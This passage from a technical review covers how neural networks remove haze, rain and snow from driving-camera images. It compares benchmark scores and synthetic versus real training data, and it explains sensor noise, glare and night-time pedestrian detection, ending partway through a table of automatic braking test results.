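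HistoFusionNet, which Heydari and colleagues built for haze at night, sorts positions in the image from dark to bright, divides them into bins and applies attention within each bin. The network can then relate two lamp glows on opposite sides of a street, even though the dark road lies between them. Another stage processes gradual changes across the image, such as overall colour and lighting, separately from edges and texture.

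Without the equation, a network can learn to handle patchy fog, uneven lighting and glow, which a single A and β cannot describe. But its output need not be a scene that could have produced the hazy image. The network must also learn the effects of fog from the training pairs, so their quality matters more than it did for DehazeNet.

### Generative models and image editors

Where fog has hidden nearly everything, many different clear images could fit what the camera recorded. A network trained to minimise pixel error tends to output something like the average of these images, which is blurred. Generative models are designed to produce one sharp, plausible image instead.

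Generative adversarial networks add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish restored images from real clear ones. The dehazing network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. RIDCP and IPC-Dehaze assemble their output from a learned dictionary of clear-image fragments. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the hazy image.

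*RTE-FM-Dehazer* (2026) criticises the dictionary methods because no physical model of haze constrains them. Their results look convincing on real scenes, but the methods tend to shift the overall lighting, alter the colours and add details that were not in the scene.

General image editors can also remove haze, although they weren't trained specifically for it. Aryashad and colleagues tested the editor Flux with two prompts. The short one was "Remove fog". The long one also asked for natural colours and told Flux to preserve the scene's layout, its objects and their relative positions. GPT-5 scored the restored visibility at 1.22 out of 5 with the short prompt and 4.30 with the long one. Twelve people who scored a subset of the images largely agreed with its scores. A DehazeFormer trained on that dataset scored 4.07, lower than Flux with the long prompt, although it kept object boundaries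 slightly clearer.

Such dependence on wording would be awkward in a safety system. The editors also work at lower resolutions than a driving camera, so the image has to be shrunk and then enlarged, or cut into tiles. Either method can shift objects by a few pixels. Each frame took more than 30 seconds to process, during which a car at 50 km/h travels over 400 metres.

### Making haze for training

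Training a dehazing network requires many pairs of hazy and clear images of the same scene. A program usually makes the hazy image from a clear photograph and a map of the distance to every pixel, either measured or estimated by another network. It picks a fog density β and an airlight brightness A, then applies the scattering equation at each pixel. One photograph can yield any number of hazy versions, and the original is a perfect reference for each. The network restores a hazy version, a formula measures the difference between the result and the original, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce that difference.

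The training loss usually has several terms. Heydari and colleagues add the pixel error, an SSIM term (weighted at 0.2), the difference between the features another network computes from the two images (0.01), and a discriminator's score (0.0005). None of these terms measures detection performance.

A network trained this way has in effect learned to undo the program that added the haze. *A Synthetic-to-Real Dehazing Method based on Domain Unification* (2025) notes that performance usually drops on real scenes. Aryashad and colleagues trained a DehazeFormer on Foggy Cityscapes. It recovered nearly all of the detection performance lost to synthetic fog, but on real fog the detector did worse with it than with no dehazing. They attribute this to overfitting to the regular patterns of synthetic fog.

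Noise probably contributes too. Adding synthetic haze to a photograph fades its noise along with the scene. At t = 0.2, noise of 2 levels shrinks to 0.4. In real fog, the light fades before it reaches the sensor, which then adds noise at full strength. A network trained on synthetic haze learns to amplify faint differences because they are reliable in those images, so on a real foggy image it will amplify noise.

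Real pairs avoid these problems but are hard to make. The NTIRE workshop, which runs a regular dehazing competition, has relied on haze machines since 2018. The organisers photograph a scene, fill it with haze and photograph it again. *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on NonHomogeneous Dehazing* (2020) lists 35 indoor and 45 outdoor pairs from 2018, Dense-Haze, which has very thick haze, from 2019, and the 55 pairs of NH-HAZE, which has patchy haze, from 2020. *NTIRE 2024 Dense and Non-Homogeneous Dehazing Challenge Report* (Ancuti, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) records 374 participants in that year's competition, but the dataset still had only 50 pairs. These sets cannot show moving traffic, and a haze machine cannot easily fill a hundred metres of road.

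### Attempts to close the gap since 2025

One approach is to make the synthetic haze patchier. *HazeFlow* (Shin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single β with a density map drawn by a random walk. A point moves randomly across the image one pixel at a time, and each step adds a unit of haze somewhere near it, so haze builds up where the point passes often and stays thin elsewhere. *API* (2026) instead learns what haze looks like from real pairs of hazy and clear images. One network reduces each image to a map of haze density, and a second rebuilds the hazy image from the clear one and the map. Changing the map's strength and reshaping it with smooth random noise then produces new haze on the same scene.

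HazeFlow also puts the physics back into the network. Written as I = A + t(J − A), the scattering equation describes a straight line from pure fog at t = 0 to the clear scene at t = 1. A hazy pixel lies somewhere on this line. The network predicts the direction J − A, and one step covers the remaining distance:

J = I + (1 − t)(J − A).

For the worked pixel, J − A is −125, and 190 + 0.76 × (−125) is again 95. A single step is much faster than the many steps of a diffusion model. The starting value of t still comes from the dark channel prior. Shin and colleagues consider this prior unreliable in the sky, so they also train the network to correct the starting value.

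Other methods include real foggy photographs in training, although these have no matching clear images. *Unsupervised Single Image Dehazing Using Dark Channel Prior Loss* (2018), an early example, trained a network to satisfy the dark channel prior, so it needed no clear images. But a network trained this way is liable to repeat the prior's errors on white vans.

Unpaired training uses a set of hazy photographs and a set of clear ones from different places. One network removes haze and a second adds it, and an image that passes through both should come back unchanged. A discriminator checks that the dehazed version looks like a clear photograph, but an image can pass this check and still show the scene incorrectly. *PRISM* (2026) also warns that this kind of training can be unstable and introduce artifacts.

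In semi-supervised training, a network already trained on synthetic pairs dehazes real photographs, and its output serves as the clear reference for further training. Shin and colleagues do this in HazeFlow's second stage, where they also let A vary across the image. In a third stage, a new copy of the network receives deliberately degraded images and learns to match what the previous copy produced from the undegraded ones. A network trained this way can learn the earlier network's mistakes. If the earlier network turns a distant cyclist into a smudge of grey road, the later one is trained to reproduce the smudge. *PRISM* raises this objection to such methods in general and notes that one of them, Colabator, reduces the problem by giving more weight to regions that look well restored.

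### Current benchmark scores

The 2026 NTIRE competition switched to nighttime haze, and HistoFusionNet beat 21 other teams to win. Heydari and colleagues also retrained four earlier networks using their published code and tested them on three daytime datasets made with haze machines. SFSNiD was designed for nighttime haze and SFMN for efficiency, while DWT-FFC and DehazeDCT were developed by some of the same researchers as HistoFusionNet. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM.

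| Network | NH-HAZE (patchy) | NH-HAZE2 (patchy) | Dense-Haze (thick) | NTIRE 2026 (night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFSNiD | 17.3 / 0.52 | 18.0 / 0.72 | 15.2 / 0.39 | – |
| SFMN | 20.4 / 0.69 | 18.9 / 0.78 | 16.9 / 0.59 | – |
| DWT-FFC | 21.6 / 0.71 | 21.4 / 0.85 | 17.1 / 0.59 | – |
| DehazeDCT | 21.6 / 0.70 | 22.3 / 0.85 | 17.9 / 0.59 | 27.5 / 0.90 |
| HistoFusionNet | 22.0 / 0.71 | 22.4 / 0.85 | 18.3 / 0.61 | 27.9 / 0.91 |

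The best score on thick haze, 18.3 decibels, means a typical error of 31 brightness levels per pixel. The pedestrian in the earlier example differed from the background by 40 levels in clear air. Some of the error is a general shift in colour or brightness, which would leave that difference intact, but PSNR does not separate this shift from other errors. The night score corresponds to an error of about 10 levels, but it is not directly comparable with the others because dark images leave less room for large errors.

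The leading networks' scores differ only slightly, and each of the three daytime test sets contains just five images. Each network also trained on other pairs from the same collection, so its scores measure how well it removes machine-made haze similar to haze it has already seen. They give little indication of how well it would work on a foggy road.

The ranking of teams in the night competition also depends on which score is used. The organisers used several, including MUSIQ, which rates how good an image looks without comparing it to a reference. Among the top five teams, the order by MUSIQ is the exact reverse of the order by PSNR. The winner had the highest PSNR of the five, 27.9, and the lowest MUSIQ score, 60.4, while the fifth-placed team had a PSNR of 26.8 and a MUSIQ score of 65.3.

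In another entry, *CLIP-Guided Data Augmentation for Night-Time Image Dehazing*, Ge, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had only 25 pairs of night images for training. They used CLIP, a network that measures how similar images are in content, to search other haze collections and pick 34 more pairs that resembled the night scenes. To steady the output, they ran their dehazing network on eight flipped and rotated copies of each image and averaged the results, which is hardly practical for every frame in a vehicle.

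They then tested the method on 20 public image pairs. Dehazing raised the PSNR from 23.5 to 24.9 when measured on brightness alone, but when measured on all three colours, it lowered the PSNR from 19.5 to 18.4 and the SSIM from 0.81 to 0.76. The hazy images were therefore closer to the clear references before dehazing, by the colour scores.

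## How one network removes rain, snow and haze

Heavy rain puts streaks in the air ahead of a car, a grey veil over distant traffic and drops on the windscreen. A dehazing network deals only with the veil. A vehicle could carry a separate network for each condition, but Li, Tan and Cheong (2020) point out in *All in One Bad Weather Removal using Architectural Search* that it would then have to choose between them and switch as the weather changed. If it chose the wrong network, it would apply the wrong correction, and in mixed weather none of the networks would be right on its own. Mixed-weather removal uses one network for all the conditions, so the vehicle doesn't have to choose.

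### Stretching contrast and filling holes

To remove haze, a network stretches the weakened contrast across the whole image, most strongly for distant objects. Snowflakes, rain streaks and drops on the lens change only the pixels they cover. *Towards Unified Deep Image Deraining* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual model of a drop on the lens, in which the drop completely replaces the scene behind it. That leaves no contrast to stretch, so the network has to fill in the covered area from the pixels around it.

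Removing rain and removing haze can interfere with each other. The dark coat in the dehazing example has a brightness of 95 in clear air and 190 in fog (A = 220, t = 0.24). If a rain streak with a brightness of 240 and an opacity of 0.3 crosses the coat, it raises one pixel to 205, 15 levels above its neighbours. Dehazing lowers the neighbours to 95 but the streak pixel only to 158, so the difference grows to 63 levels. A network tuned to erase small pale marks can also erase a distant signpost, because it looks like a small pale mark in fog.

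The amplified streaks may explain why the order of repairs matters. Li, Tan and Cheong ran a rain-removal network and a dehazing network one after the other on images with both rain and fog. For the two rain-removal networks they tested, removing the rain first gave a PSNR of 15.7 and 15.9 decibels, while dehazing first gave 13.4 and 14.7. Their single network, which had trained on such images, reached 24.7. *Towards Efficient Single Image Dehazing and Desnowing* also describes the incompatible physics of haze and snow as a considerable challenge for one compact network.

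### The standard training sets

Most mixed-weather networks learn from the same three datasets.

- Snow100K has 100,000 images with synthetic snow, half of them for training, and a test set in three grades of snowfall. It also includes 1,329 real snowy photographs, which have no clean references.
- Outdoor-Rain has synthetic rain streaks and fog together. Its 9,000 training images come from only 600 clean scenes, each in 15 versions.
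- Raindrop has 1,119 pairs of real photographs, with and without drops in front of the camera.

In *TransWeather*, Valanarasu, Yasarla and Patel (2021) gave the name All-Weather to a mix of 9,000 images from each of the first two datasets and 1,069 from the third. In this mix, fog appears only with rain, and the snow has no haze behind it. The three datasets also differ in resolution and style, as Guan, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *WeatherBench*. A network could therefore do well by identifying an image's source dataset and applying the matching repair, which would not prepare it for snow in fog.

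### Designs from 2020 to 2025

Li, Tan and Cheong's network, All-in-One, has three encoders that turn images into features. One handles rain with fog, one handles snow and one handles drops on the lens. A shared decoder turns the features into a clean image. An automated search chose the operations between the encoders and the decoder from a list that included some suited to particular weather. One of these imitates subtracting each pixel's lowest colour value from its highest. A colourless streak adds the same amount to all three colour values, so the subtraction removes it. But someone still had to tell the network which encoder to use, so the switching problem remained.

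TransWeather has a single encoder and 512 weather queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training. The network compares each query with the features at every position in the image and mixes those features, giving more weight to the ones that match the query. When Valanarasu and colleagues plotted eight of the queries, three responded to fog across the whole image, three to scattered rain streaks and two to snow. Eight queries out of 512 are little evidence, but the pattern fits the difference between fog, which veils the whole image, and rain and snow, which cover some of its pixels. In one of their tests, adding the queries raised the PSNR on images with drops on the lens from 32.4 to 34.6. In their main comparison, however, the same finished network scores 28.8 on that dataset, below All-in-One's 31.1, so it is hard to say how much the queries help.

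Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Restoring Vision in Adverse Weather Conditions with Patch-Based Denoising Diffusion Models*, took a generative approach, usually called WeatherDiffusion. In training, a program blends a clean image J with random noise ε:

x = √a · J + √(1 − a) · ε.

The value of a falls towards zero as the noise increases. The network receives x and the weather-damaged image and learns to predict ε. To restore a photograph, it starts from pure noise. It then predicts ε, solves the equation for J, adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise and repeats these steps. It works on small, overlapping square patches and averages their noise predictions at every step so that neighbouring patches match.

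This is very slow. With patches 64 pixels wide and 16 pixels apart, a 256 by 256 image contains 169 patches, so 25 steps require 4,225 patch calculations. Xu and colleagues timed it at 17.9 seconds per image. At that rate, a driving frame of 1024 by 2048 pixels would take about nine and a half minutes.

Other networks adapt to the weather they estimate from the image. *MWFormer* (Zhu, Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to set some of the restoration network's parameters, and a user can tune the result to one weather type or a mixture without retraining. PromptIR (2023) similarly mixes learned vectors, called prompts, into the features. WGWS-Net, presented in *Learning Weather-General and Weather-Specific Features for Image Restoration* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses some parameters for all weather and others for one type each. Xu and colleagues object that WGWS-Net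 needs to know the weather type in advance and that MWFormer needs several passes for mixed weather.

*JarvisIR* (2025) returns to separate networks but automates the choice among them. A model that handles both images and text takes the photograph and selects which specialised restoration networks to run, and in what order. It is trained on CleanBench, which contains 150,000 instruction-response pairs for synthetic images and 80,000 for real ones. A second training stage uses feedback to tune the choices on real photographs that have no clean references. The reported gain is 50% in the average of the "perception metrics" on real images. In this literature the phrase usually means scores of how good an image looks, so the figure is weak evidence of better detection. Running a large model before the restoration networks also adds delay, and a poorly ordered sequence could amplify streaks,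 as in the example above.

The 2026 network described next outperforms the older designs on the standard test sets. The table gives PSNR in decibels, as reported by Xu and colleagues.

| Network | Rain with fog (Outdoor-Rain) | Lens drops (Raindrop) | Heavy snow (Snow100K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-One | 24.7 | 31.1 | 28.3 |
| TransWeather | 28.8 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| WeatherDiffusion | 29.6 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
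| MWFormer | 30.2 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| WeatherNet (2026) | 31.3 | 32.7 | 32.1 |

Since 2020, scores have risen by 6.6 decibels on rain with fog but only 1.6 on lens drops. Another recent network shows that these scores can mean little on a road. In *WeatherRemover*, Qu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 30.9 decibels on heavy snow, at about a tenth of a second per image. On real photographs of bad weather, their network cleared nearby haze but struggled with complex backgrounds and left much of the dense snow in place.

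### One image through WeatherNet

Xu and colleagues built WeatherNet around their weather model, in which visible particles hang in front of a scene already veiled by fog. An image passes through it in five steps:

1. A first network estimates the transmission t and the particle opacity α at each pixel, the particles' brightness O, and one airlight brightness A for the whole image.
2. A formula removes the particles: B = (I − αO) / (1 − α).
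3. A second formula removes the veil: J = (B − A(1 − t)) / t.
4. A second network receives this rough restoration, the original image and the first network's features. It gathers useful features from elsewhere in the image in two ways, one suited to haze and one to particles.
5. It weights the two sets of features at each position, adds them and produces the final image.

For the streak pixel of 205, step 2 gives (205 − 72) / 0.7 = 190 and step 3 gives 95, the coat's true brightness. But these steps magnify small errors. If the first network estimates α as 0.25 instead of 0.3, the result is 109. For a dense snowflake with α = 0.95, the two divisions together would multiply any error in the pixel by 83, so the formulas alone are not enough to restore the image.

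Step 4 is where the network handles the conflict between the two repairs, with a separate kind of attention for each. For haze, the network compares positions across the whole image and favours those with a similar transmission:

score = feature match + k₁ [1 − (tᵢ − tⱼ)²].

Two cars at similar distances on opposite sides of the road have lost about the same share of their contrast, so features from one can help restore the other. For particles, the network looks only within a small window and favours uncovered positions:

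score = feature match + k₂ (1 − α).

The network learns k₁ and k₂ during training. If k₂ were 1, a position with no flake over it would get 2.7 times the weight of an equally well-matched position that a flake hides completely. Using neighbours in this way works when the flake is in front of a plain wall. If the flake hides a distant cyclist's whole body, the visible neighbours show only the wall and don't help recover the cyclist.

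Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately. The first network alone scored 24.9 decibels and the second alone 24.0. Together they reached 25.6, and adding the two kinds of attention raised this to 27.2. When the researchers replaced the first network with an ordinary restoration network that estimates no physical quantities, the pair scored only 24.3, which is good evidence that the physical model helps. The terms with t and α in the attention scores added less, about half a decibel.

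Weather30K, the training set made for WeatherNet, contains 30,000 synthetic images split equally between haze, rain and snow, with fog in half of the rain and snow images. Its attenuation coefficient ranges from 0.005 to 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a nominal visibility of 600 down to 100 metres, so the 50-metre fog in the earlier examples is denser than any in the set. WeatherNet takes 0.031 seconds to process a 256 by 256 pixel image on a 2018 graphics card. At the same rate per pixel, a full driving frame would take about a second.

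### What WeatherNet does for detection and segmentation

Xu and colleagues also passed restored images to detectors trained on clear images. They used 600 synthetic images based on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as well as real hazy traffic images from RTTS and real rainy surveillance images from a 2019 deraining benchmark. The table gives mAP in per cent. Two-Stage, from 2022, is a single network trained to imitate several teacher networks.

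| Input to the detector | Synthetic haze | Synthetic rain | Synthetic snow | Real haze | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestored | 33.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 21.7 |
| TransWeather | 35.4 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 37.7 | 16.7 |
| Two-Stage | 36.4 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 50.6 | 20.4 |
| WeatherDiffusion | 36.0 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| WGWS-Net | 36.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 49.7 | 17.4 |
| MWFormer | 35.7 | 40.6 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 22.0 |
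| WeatherNet | 37.0 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 22.4 |
| Clean original | 38.1 | 44.9 | 52.6 | – | – |

Every network helped on synthetic weather. WeatherNet recovered 78% of the loss in haze, 70% in rain and 57% in snow, as one would expect if opaque snowflakes destroy more of the image than haze does. MWFormer did better than WeatherNet in snow.

On real images, four of the six networks made detection worse in both haze and rain than it was without restoration. TransWeather lowered the detector's score by 12 points in real haze. Only WeatherNet improved detection in both conditions, by 2.6 points in haze and 0.7 in rain, though the gain in rain is too small to matter much. Xu and colleagues did not test a detector trained on bad weather, so their results do not show whether restoration was the best remedy, even in haze.

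The segmentation test used 500 synthetic street images and a network trained on clear ones. WeatherNet raised the network's mean IoU from 51.4% to 66.3% in haze, from 5.0% to 51.7% in rain and from 19.7% to 53.2% in snow. On the clean originals, the network scored 70.5% to 72.9%. The 5.0% score in rain is extremely low, and the ACDC networks did far better in real rain. However, they had trained on real rain, and Xu and colleagues' synthetic rain may also be unusually disruptive.

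PSNR was a poor predictor of segmentation results. WeatherDiffusion had the lowest PSNR of the six networks on all three types of synthetic weather but came second in segmentation on each. One possible reason is that diffusion produces sharp edges, which help separate road from pavement even when the brightness is slightly off.

### Photographing weather from machines

The gap between synthetic and real weather in these results is a reason to train on real pairs of clean and weather-affected photographs. Guan and colleagues built a portable rig with a rain sprayer, a snow machine and a haze generator, and photographed outdoor scenes by day and night with a camera on a tripod. They sprayed rain first, then snow, and left haze until last because it lingers. They took clean photographs before and after each stage, and a program matched each weather-affected patch to the best-fitting clean patch.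 They kept 42,002 of the 50,000 pairs and set aside 600 of those for testing.

They compared 15 networks on WeatherBench. The table gives PSNR in decibels for ten of them, measured on brightness alone.

| Network | Designed for | Haze | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWFormer | Mixed weather | 24.4 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| DehazeFormer | Haze | 24.1 | 36.1 | 28.9 |
| MPRNet | General restoration | 23.3 | 36.1 | 29.2 |
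| AdaIR | Mixed degradations | 23.1 | 34.9 | 28.4 |
| DiffUIR | Mixed degradations | 22.7 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| SnowFormer | Snow | 22.7 | 35.2 | 29.3 |
| NeRD-Rain | Rain | 21.5 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| PromptIR | Mixed degradations | 21.1 | 34.5 | 27.9 |
| TransWeather | Mixed weather | 19.8 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| WGWS-Net | Mixed weather | 13.8 | 37.1 | 20.8 |

Haze was the hardest condition for every network. A high rain score does not show that rain is easy to remove, because streaks leave most pixels almost untouched and a rainy image can score well before any restoration. Guan and colleagues give no scores for the unrestored images, so their results don't show how much the networks improved them. Good performance on one condition can come at the expense of another, as with WGWS-Net, which had the best rain score of all 15 networks and the worst haze score.

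In Guan and colleagues' results, the five networks designed for a single type of degradation average 28.2 decibels over the three conditions, while the eight designed for several types average 26.8, even though the paper concludes that mixed-weather networks generalise better on average. MWFormer, a multi-weather network, scores highest, but DehazeFormer, designed for haze, is only 0.2 decibels behind. A multi-weather design seems to matter less than having all the weather types in the training data.

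Training on the real pairs in WeatherBench helped only a little on other datasets. The researchers trained three networks, once on WeatherBench and once on a mixture of older datasets, then tested them on three other collections. WeatherBench training gave a PSNR 0.3 to 0.6 decibels higher than the mixture did, reaching between 18.9 and 20.5, but it lowered PromptIR's SSIM from 0.68 to 0.65.

The setting also limits what WeatherBench can show about driving. To keep the pairs aligned, Guan and colleagues chose overcast days with almost no wind and static scenes such as buildings, so the images contain no moving pedestrians, cyclists or traffic. They also cleaned the lens regularly, which removed one of the main causes of trouble in rain. WeatherBench has no detection test.

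A network trained on artificial haze from a machine might never learn how quickly contrast falls with distance in natural fog. Suppose the machine fills the first 10 metres in front of the camera and halves the light passing through. A wall 20 metres away and a van 100 metres away then both have t = 0.5. In natural fog with t = 0.5 at 20 metres, the van would have t = 0.03.

### Learning from failed restorations

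In *Learning from Failure*, Cap and Cham (2026) apply semi-supervised training, described above for dehazing, to mixed weather. They train on the All-Weather mix, which has clean references, and on real photographs of haze, rain and snow, which don't. They use two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Training adjusts the student's parameters gradually, as usual, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

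For each real photograph, an automatic quality scorer rates the original, the student's restoration and the teacher's. If the teacher's version scores higher than the other two and the best earlier version, it becomes the reference for that photograph. Previous methods discarded the versions that failed this test. Cap and Cham also keep the highest-rated failure and train the student to make its output less like it, because it shows the kind of mistake the network makes, such as a colour shift or leftover haze.

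They add a check on structure using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave gives its strength and the phase gives its position, so phase carries most of the information about where edges lie. The phase loss is

w · (difference from the reference) + (1 − w) · (difference from the original photograph),

where w is the reference's quality score divided by the sum of the two scores. If the reference scores 4 and the original 1, w is 0.8. The idea is to trust the original more when the weather is mild. But a restoration becomes the reference only by outscoring the original, so w is always above one half, and the photograph the camera took never has the larger say. A good-looking restoration that has lost a faint pedestrian could still become the reference.

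Cap and Cham tested their network on real photographs with LIQE, which rates image quality without a reference image on a scale from 1 to 5. The network averaged 3.53, against 3.39 for MODEM (2025), 3.29 for HOGformer (2026) and 2.07 for TransWeather. Most of its lead over MODEM came from haze, and MODEM scored slightly higher in rain. Without the failures and the phase loss, the network averaged 2.43. Keeping the failures raised the average to 3.10, and adding the phase loss raised it to 3.53.

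The method also depends heavily on the automatic scorer used to judge image quality during training, and a poor choice can give very bad results. Replacing RALI, the scorer the researchers chose, with MUSIQ lowered the LIQE rating in haze from 3.26 to 1.33. Using LIQE itself as the scorer gave about 1.03 in all three conditions, close to the lowest possible rating.

Combined weather remains difficult. On a separate synthetic dataset that none of the networks had trained on, Cap and Cham's network reached these scores:

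| Weather in the image | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Snow | 33.5 |
| Rain | 24.0 |
| Rain and snow | 22.8 |
| Haze and rain | 21.4 |
| Haze | 19.9 |
| Haze and snow | 17.3 |
| Haze, rain and snow | 14.5 |

The last score corresponds to a typical error of 48 brightness levels, and MODEM and HOGformer did slightly worse. Oddly, all three networks scored higher on haze with rain than on haze alone. This may be because fog in the All-Weather mix always comes with rain.

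The network processes a 256 by 256 image in 21 milliseconds, compared with 101 for MODEM and 219 for HOGformer. These times come from an H100, a data-centre processor, and a full driving frame has 32 times as many pixels.

To test detection, Cap and Cham restored 1,000 images with rain, haze or snow and ran YOLOv12-Large, a recent detector, on the results. The images came from paired datasets, so they could label the clean versions and reuse the bounding boxes. The table gives average precision in per cent.

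| Restoration network | AP@0.5:0.95 | AP@0.5 | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and Cham | 35.3 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| PromptIR | 31.2 | 33.7 | 42.1 | 31.1 |
| AirNet | 31.0 | 32.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Uformer | 29.6 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| DFPIR | 28.8 | 30.9 | 27.4 | 30.1 |

The 4.1-point lead over PromptIR is substantial, but Cap and Cham give no score for the unrestored or clean images, so the test ranks restoration networks without showing whether any of them improved detection. On Xu and colleagues' real images, most restoration networks did not improve detection. Detectors normally find large objects more easily than small ones, but four of the five rows show the reverse, which raises doubts about the labels or the mix of objects. Cap and Cham left MODEM and HOGformer, their closest rivals on image quality, out of the detection test, and they did not test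 segmentation.

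## How darkness and glare damage the image, and what brightening can do

At night, even without fog or rain, so little light reaches the camera's sensor that random noise can hide a pedestrian, while headlights in the same frame may be too bright to measure. About 77% of the estimated 7,318 pedestrians killed on American roads in 2023 died at night, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

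### Photon noise and read noise

Light arrives as photons, at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the actual count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation, called photon noise, is a property of light, so even a perfect sensor would record it. The electronics that measure the pixel's charge add read noise, r, which is a few electrons in a good sensor. The two are independent, so their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

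SNR = N / √(N + r²).

(Strictly, N counts only the photons that the sensor converts into electrons.)

By day, a pixel pointed at a grey coat might collect 10,000 photons. With a read noise of 3, the SNR is 100, so the measured brightness is typically wrong by 1%. On an unlit road the same pixel might collect 25 photons. The SNR is then 4.3, and the typical error is 23%.

Detection depends on whether the coat stands out from its background. Suppose the coat supplies 25 photons per pixel and the background supplies 16. The difference is 9, and the noise in that difference is √(25 + 9 + 16 + 9), or 7.7, so the ratio of contrast to noise is 1.2. In daylight, with 10,000 photons per pixel from the coat and the same proportions, the ratio would be 28.

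Averaging over many pixels reduces noise. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a pedestrian's head 30 metres away covers roughly 10 by 10 pixels. Averaging those 100 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of ten and raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 12, which is plenty.

The ratio falls quickly with distance. Headlamp light spreads out as it travels, so a pedestrian twice as far away receives a quarter of the light and each pixel collects a quarter of the photons. The pedestrian also covers a quarter as many pixels. At 60 metres, if the background dims in proportion, the ratio for the head drops from 12 to about 2.

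Low beams make this worse. To avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, they have a sharp upper edge that typically slopes down by about 1 centimetre per metre. If the headlamp is 65 centimetres above the road, the edge is 35 centimetres high at 30 metres and meets the road at 65 metres. The bright part of the beam reaches only the shins of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and the coat gets only the weaker stray light above the edge. The edge is usually higher on the kerb side, so someone stepping off the pavement is better lit than someone crossing from the far side.

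### Exposure and motion blur

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs whatever moves. Take a pedestrian 20 metres away, crossing at 1.5 metres per second. In 1/30 of a second the pedestrian moves 5 centimetres, which a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels records as a smear of 1,500 × 0.05 / 20 = 3.75 pixels. If the coat supplies its 25 photons in 1/120 of a second, the options are:

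| Exposure (s) | Photons per pixel | SNR | Blur (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/480 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 1/120 | 25 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 1/30 | 100 | 9.6 | 3.75 |

A camera running at 30 frames per second cannot expose for longer than 1/30 of a second.

A smear of 3.75 pixels is small against a body nearly 40 pixels wide, but the legs move faster. A walker's foot is on the ground for about 60% of each stride, so it has to average 2.5 times walking speed during the other 40%. In the longest exposure it smears by about 9 pixels, roughly the width of a shin. If the car is also turning at 10 degrees per second, everything in the image smears by another 9 pixels.

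Turning up the sensor's gain multiplies the signal and the photon noise alike without collecting more light, so it helps only by lifting both above the noise that later electronics add. A wider lens collects more light, and adding up the charge from blocks of four pixels gives each output pixel more light. Combining pixels this way roughly doubles the SNR but halves the resolution, leaving the head at 60 metres between two and three pixels wide.

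### Saturation, flare and low sun

A pixel can hold a limited charge, say 10,000 electrons. Above that limit it is saturated and records the same value however much more light arrives. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the brightest measurable signal is about 3,300 times the faintest, a dynamic range of 70 decibels. An oncoming headlamp can be 100,000 times as bright as a dark coat. If each pixel on the coat receives 25 photons, each pixel on the lamp receives 2.5 million but records only 10,000 electrons.

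Many automotive sensors address this by combining a long exposure with one or more short ones. An exposure a thousand times shorter would record the lamp at 2,500 and extend the range to about 130 decibels. The coat would still depend on the long exposure. Combining exposures can leave false edges on moving objects, because each exposure records them in a different place. Since LED lamps often pulse hundreds of times a second, a very short exposure can fall between two pulses and show a lit traffic signal as dark.

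Bright light also spreads beyond the pixels it saturates. Some of it reflects between the lens surfaces and appears as discs and streaks of flare. Dust, scratches and water on the windscreen scatter more of it across the frame as a veil, like the airlight in fog. If the veil adds 400 photons to every pixel in the night example, the coat still exceeds the background by 9 photons, but the noise in that difference rises from 7.7 to 29 because the veil's photons also arrive at random. The ratio of contrast to noise falls from 1.2 to 0.3. A program can subtract the average veil from the image but not its noise.

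Low sun can produce a similar result in daylight. With the sun ahead, the side of a pedestrian that faces the camera is in shadow. An automatic exposure control that keeps the bright sky from saturating might cut the exposure to a hundredth, leaving that side with an SNR of 9.6 and 100 photons per pixel instead of 10,000. The pedestrian may still show up as a silhouette against a bright sky, but may not against a dark hedge. If the road is wet, the sun's reflection can also saturate the part of the image where the pedestrian's legs are.

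### How well vehicles find pedestrians at night

Detection benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a driving system detects people on dark roads. *C2FXNet* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mAP of 71.1% on ExDark with a detector trained for fog and darkness, but ExDark includes indoor scenes, and the score averages results for people with those for cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. Automatic braking tests are more relevant, although they measure the whole system, which usually includes radar.

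US regulators do not think these systems are good enough yet. A federal rule adopted in 2024 requires new cars to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

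AAA researchers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the road at walking pace, on dry asphalt with low beams and no street lighting. When a car gave a warning, the driver released the accelerator but did not brake. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models had hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, without giving a warning or braking.

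| Car | Runs with a warning | Runs without impact | Distance at warning (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 21–24 |
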